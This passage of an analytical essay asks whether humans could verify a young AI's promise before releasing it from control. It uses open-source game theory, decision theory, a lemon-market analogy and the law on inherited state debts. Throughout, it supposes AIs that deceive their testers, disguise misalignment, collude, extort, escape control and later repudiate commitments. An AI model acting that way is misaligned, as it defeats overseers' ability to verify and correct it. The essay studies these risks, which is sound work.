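4. So there is a proof that both programs will cooperate. Each finds it and cooperates.

The two FairBots can even be written in different programming languages. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can get a FairBot to cooperate while defecting against it. The 2016 paper extends this kind of cooperation to programs with limited computing power.

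FairBot plays only once, so it has no reputation to protect and nobody can punish it later. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so the opponent gains by cooperating. Humans could use the same rule by freeing an AI only if they could prove that it would keep its promise after becoming a superintelligence.

Suppose freedom is worth 1,000 to the AI and keeping its promise would reduce that by 100. An AI that would keep the promise goes free and ends up with 900, while one that would break it stays under human control and gets nothing. The AI's situation is like that of the man in the desert whose driver can see his intentions.

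Once it is free, the AI still has to decide whether to hand over the 100. On the standard theory of rational choice, it should consider only what its decision will cause, so it should keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed an alternative, functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every instance of its reasoning, including the one that humans examined before freeing the AI. On that view, the AI should pay. Even an AI that followed the standard theory might want, while it was young, to turn itself into one that would pay, since humans would then free it.

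People who would free any AI that asks give it no such reason to keep its promise. FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, but Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which defects against such a program. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Similarly, a superintelligence might conclude that people would have released it whatever it planned to do, and that it owed them nothing for their trust.

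### Why humans would have to read the future system

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and the calculations might take impossibly long. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that a 2013 tournament let programs read each other's code, but analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

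Glass avoids the difficulty by using strategies written in ordinary English. One player either splits a sum of money or keeps it all, and a language model determines which by reading both players' strategies. Strategies that share with cooperators and take from exploiters do best. With a sum of 60, sharing helps the receiver about five times as much as it hurts the giver, because Glass assumes that money matters less to a player who already has more.

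Each strategy in Glass's tournament plays both roles, however, so it has a reason to be generous when it is strong. A superintelligence would not expect to play the weak role, so it would lack that reason. The powerful player in Glass's game also reads the weak one, whereas in the bargain the weaker party has to read the stronger one.

Humans would have to work out what a young AI would become and how that later system would decide, not just what the young AI sincerely believes about itself. The AI could offer them tools for this, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell whether the tools worked. A young AI might be wrong about its own future, and a more intelligent one might be able to fool people. Yudkowsky and Soares also know of no provable theorem that would guarantee an AI's good behaviour in an unfamiliar world.

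Superintelligences might be able to read each other, but this could hurt people as well as help them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that when two AI agents are each tempted to report the other, cooperation between them means collusion. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that language models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies when they played with programs that others could read. An AI that could bind itself to a promise could presumably also bind itself to a threat. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list extortion among the risks of commitment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

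### What happens when buyers cannot tell

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans bargaining with a superintelligence to someone buying a used car. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The salesman asks for $8,000 and says the car works. He knows whether this is true, but the buyer doesn't.

Suppose also that 60% of the cars work and that an honest salesman won't sell a working one for less than $7,000. A car chosen at random is worth only $6,000 to the buyer on average, so she won't pay $7,000. The honest salesmen leave, and only broken cars remain. If she could have recognized a working car, the $8,000 sale would have left her $2,000 better off and the salesman at least $1,000 better off. Even an honest salesman and his buyer lose these gains because other salesmen are dishonest.

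An inspection could save the deal. If a mechanic passes 90% of working cars and 30% of broken ones, about 82% of the cars that pass will work, so a car that passes is worth about $8,200 to the buyer, which is just enough. If salesmen learn to disguise broken cars so that 90% of those pass too, she learns nothing from the inspection and the deal fails again.

An honest AI that humans couldn't tell from a dishonest one would be in the honest salesman's position. Humans would also need to be more certain than the buyer. If a kept promise would bring them a gain of 1 and a broken one a loss of 99, they would need to be at least 99% sure that the AI would keep its promise. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a similar case, in which a misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so people can't learn from the messages which kind it is.

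An imperfect test could still give an AI a reason to become honest if the promise was small. Suppose that humans free 90% of AIs that would keep their promise and 60% of those that would not, and that freedom is again worth 1,000. An AI that would break its promise can expect 600. One that would give up *R* to keep its promise can expect 0.9 × (1,000 − *R*), which is at least as good if *R* is no more than about 333. But if dishonest AIs could pass the test as often as honest ones, this reason would disappear. Even with a test that provided this reason, humans might find the risk of freeing a dishonest AI too great.

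### Whether a promise binds a later self

Even an accurate reading of a young AI might not be enough, because the AI could later rewrite itself. States change too, and international law holds a state to debts that its earlier governments took on. In 1923, William Howard Taft, then US Chief Justice, arbitrated a dispute between Britain and Costa Rica over contracts made under Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fallen two years later. The next government had cancelled the contracts. Taft ruled that Tinoco's government could bind the state, even though it had taken power unconstitutionally. But he did not require Costa Rica to repay money that the Royal Bank of Canada had provided as Tinoco prepared to leave, because the bank should have known the money was for his personal use.

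Four years later, the jurist Alexander Sack set out a broader exception for "odious" debts. On the usual reading, a debt is odious if a despotic government borrowed the money without the people's consent and did not spend it for their benefit, and the lender knew this. The exception remains contested. Critics worry that it would let new governments escape debts they simply disliked, and would discourage lending. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some American officials described Saddam Hussein's debts as odious, but the government creditors who agreed in 2004 to cancel 80% of what Iraq owed them did not rely on the doctrine.

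A superintelligence could similarly complain that its younger self made its promise only because humans threatened to switch it off, and that those humans knew it could not foresee what it would become. International law treats a treaty as void if one state used an unlawful threat of force to make another sign it. Humans might reply that they had the right to keep control of a system they had built, but there would be no independent court to decide the question.

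The rule for states also depends on outsiders who keep holding a new government responsible for the old one's debts. In 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the Tsar's debts. In 1996, when Russia wanted to borrow abroad again, it agreed to pay France $400 million towards settling them. The wish to borrow gave its new leaders a practical reason to settle, whether or not they felt bound by the Tsar's promises.

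Without outside pressure, a rewritten superintelligence would need its own reason to keep an earlier promise. A young AI might also promise that its successor will do something, without having the power to ensure it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which an AI agent promises something its setup doesn't allow. A chatbot that offers to remind someone of an appointment tomorrow may not be lying, but its promise is worthless if it has no memory between conversations and no way to send messages.

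If the AI truly valued keeping its word, it would have a reason to give its successors the same value, because otherwise they might break its promises. But it would then face the same problem its developers had faced in making a more capable system want the right things. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the value, the value would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 90%. An AI that cared about people would have the same difficulty passing on that concern.

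An AI's motive to be predictable might survive a change in its values, because the later system would owe its freedom to what humans had foreseen. But humans would have to foresee the change as well. If they had examined only the young AI, and its successor reasoned differently, they would not have predicted the successor's choice, and its willingness to break the promise would not have stopped them from freeing the AI.

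Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. The arrangement works only if she can still refuse him when he is older. A young AI could try to bind its later self in a similar way by giving another party control over part of its resources, but humans would have to be sure that the superintelligence it became could not take that control back.
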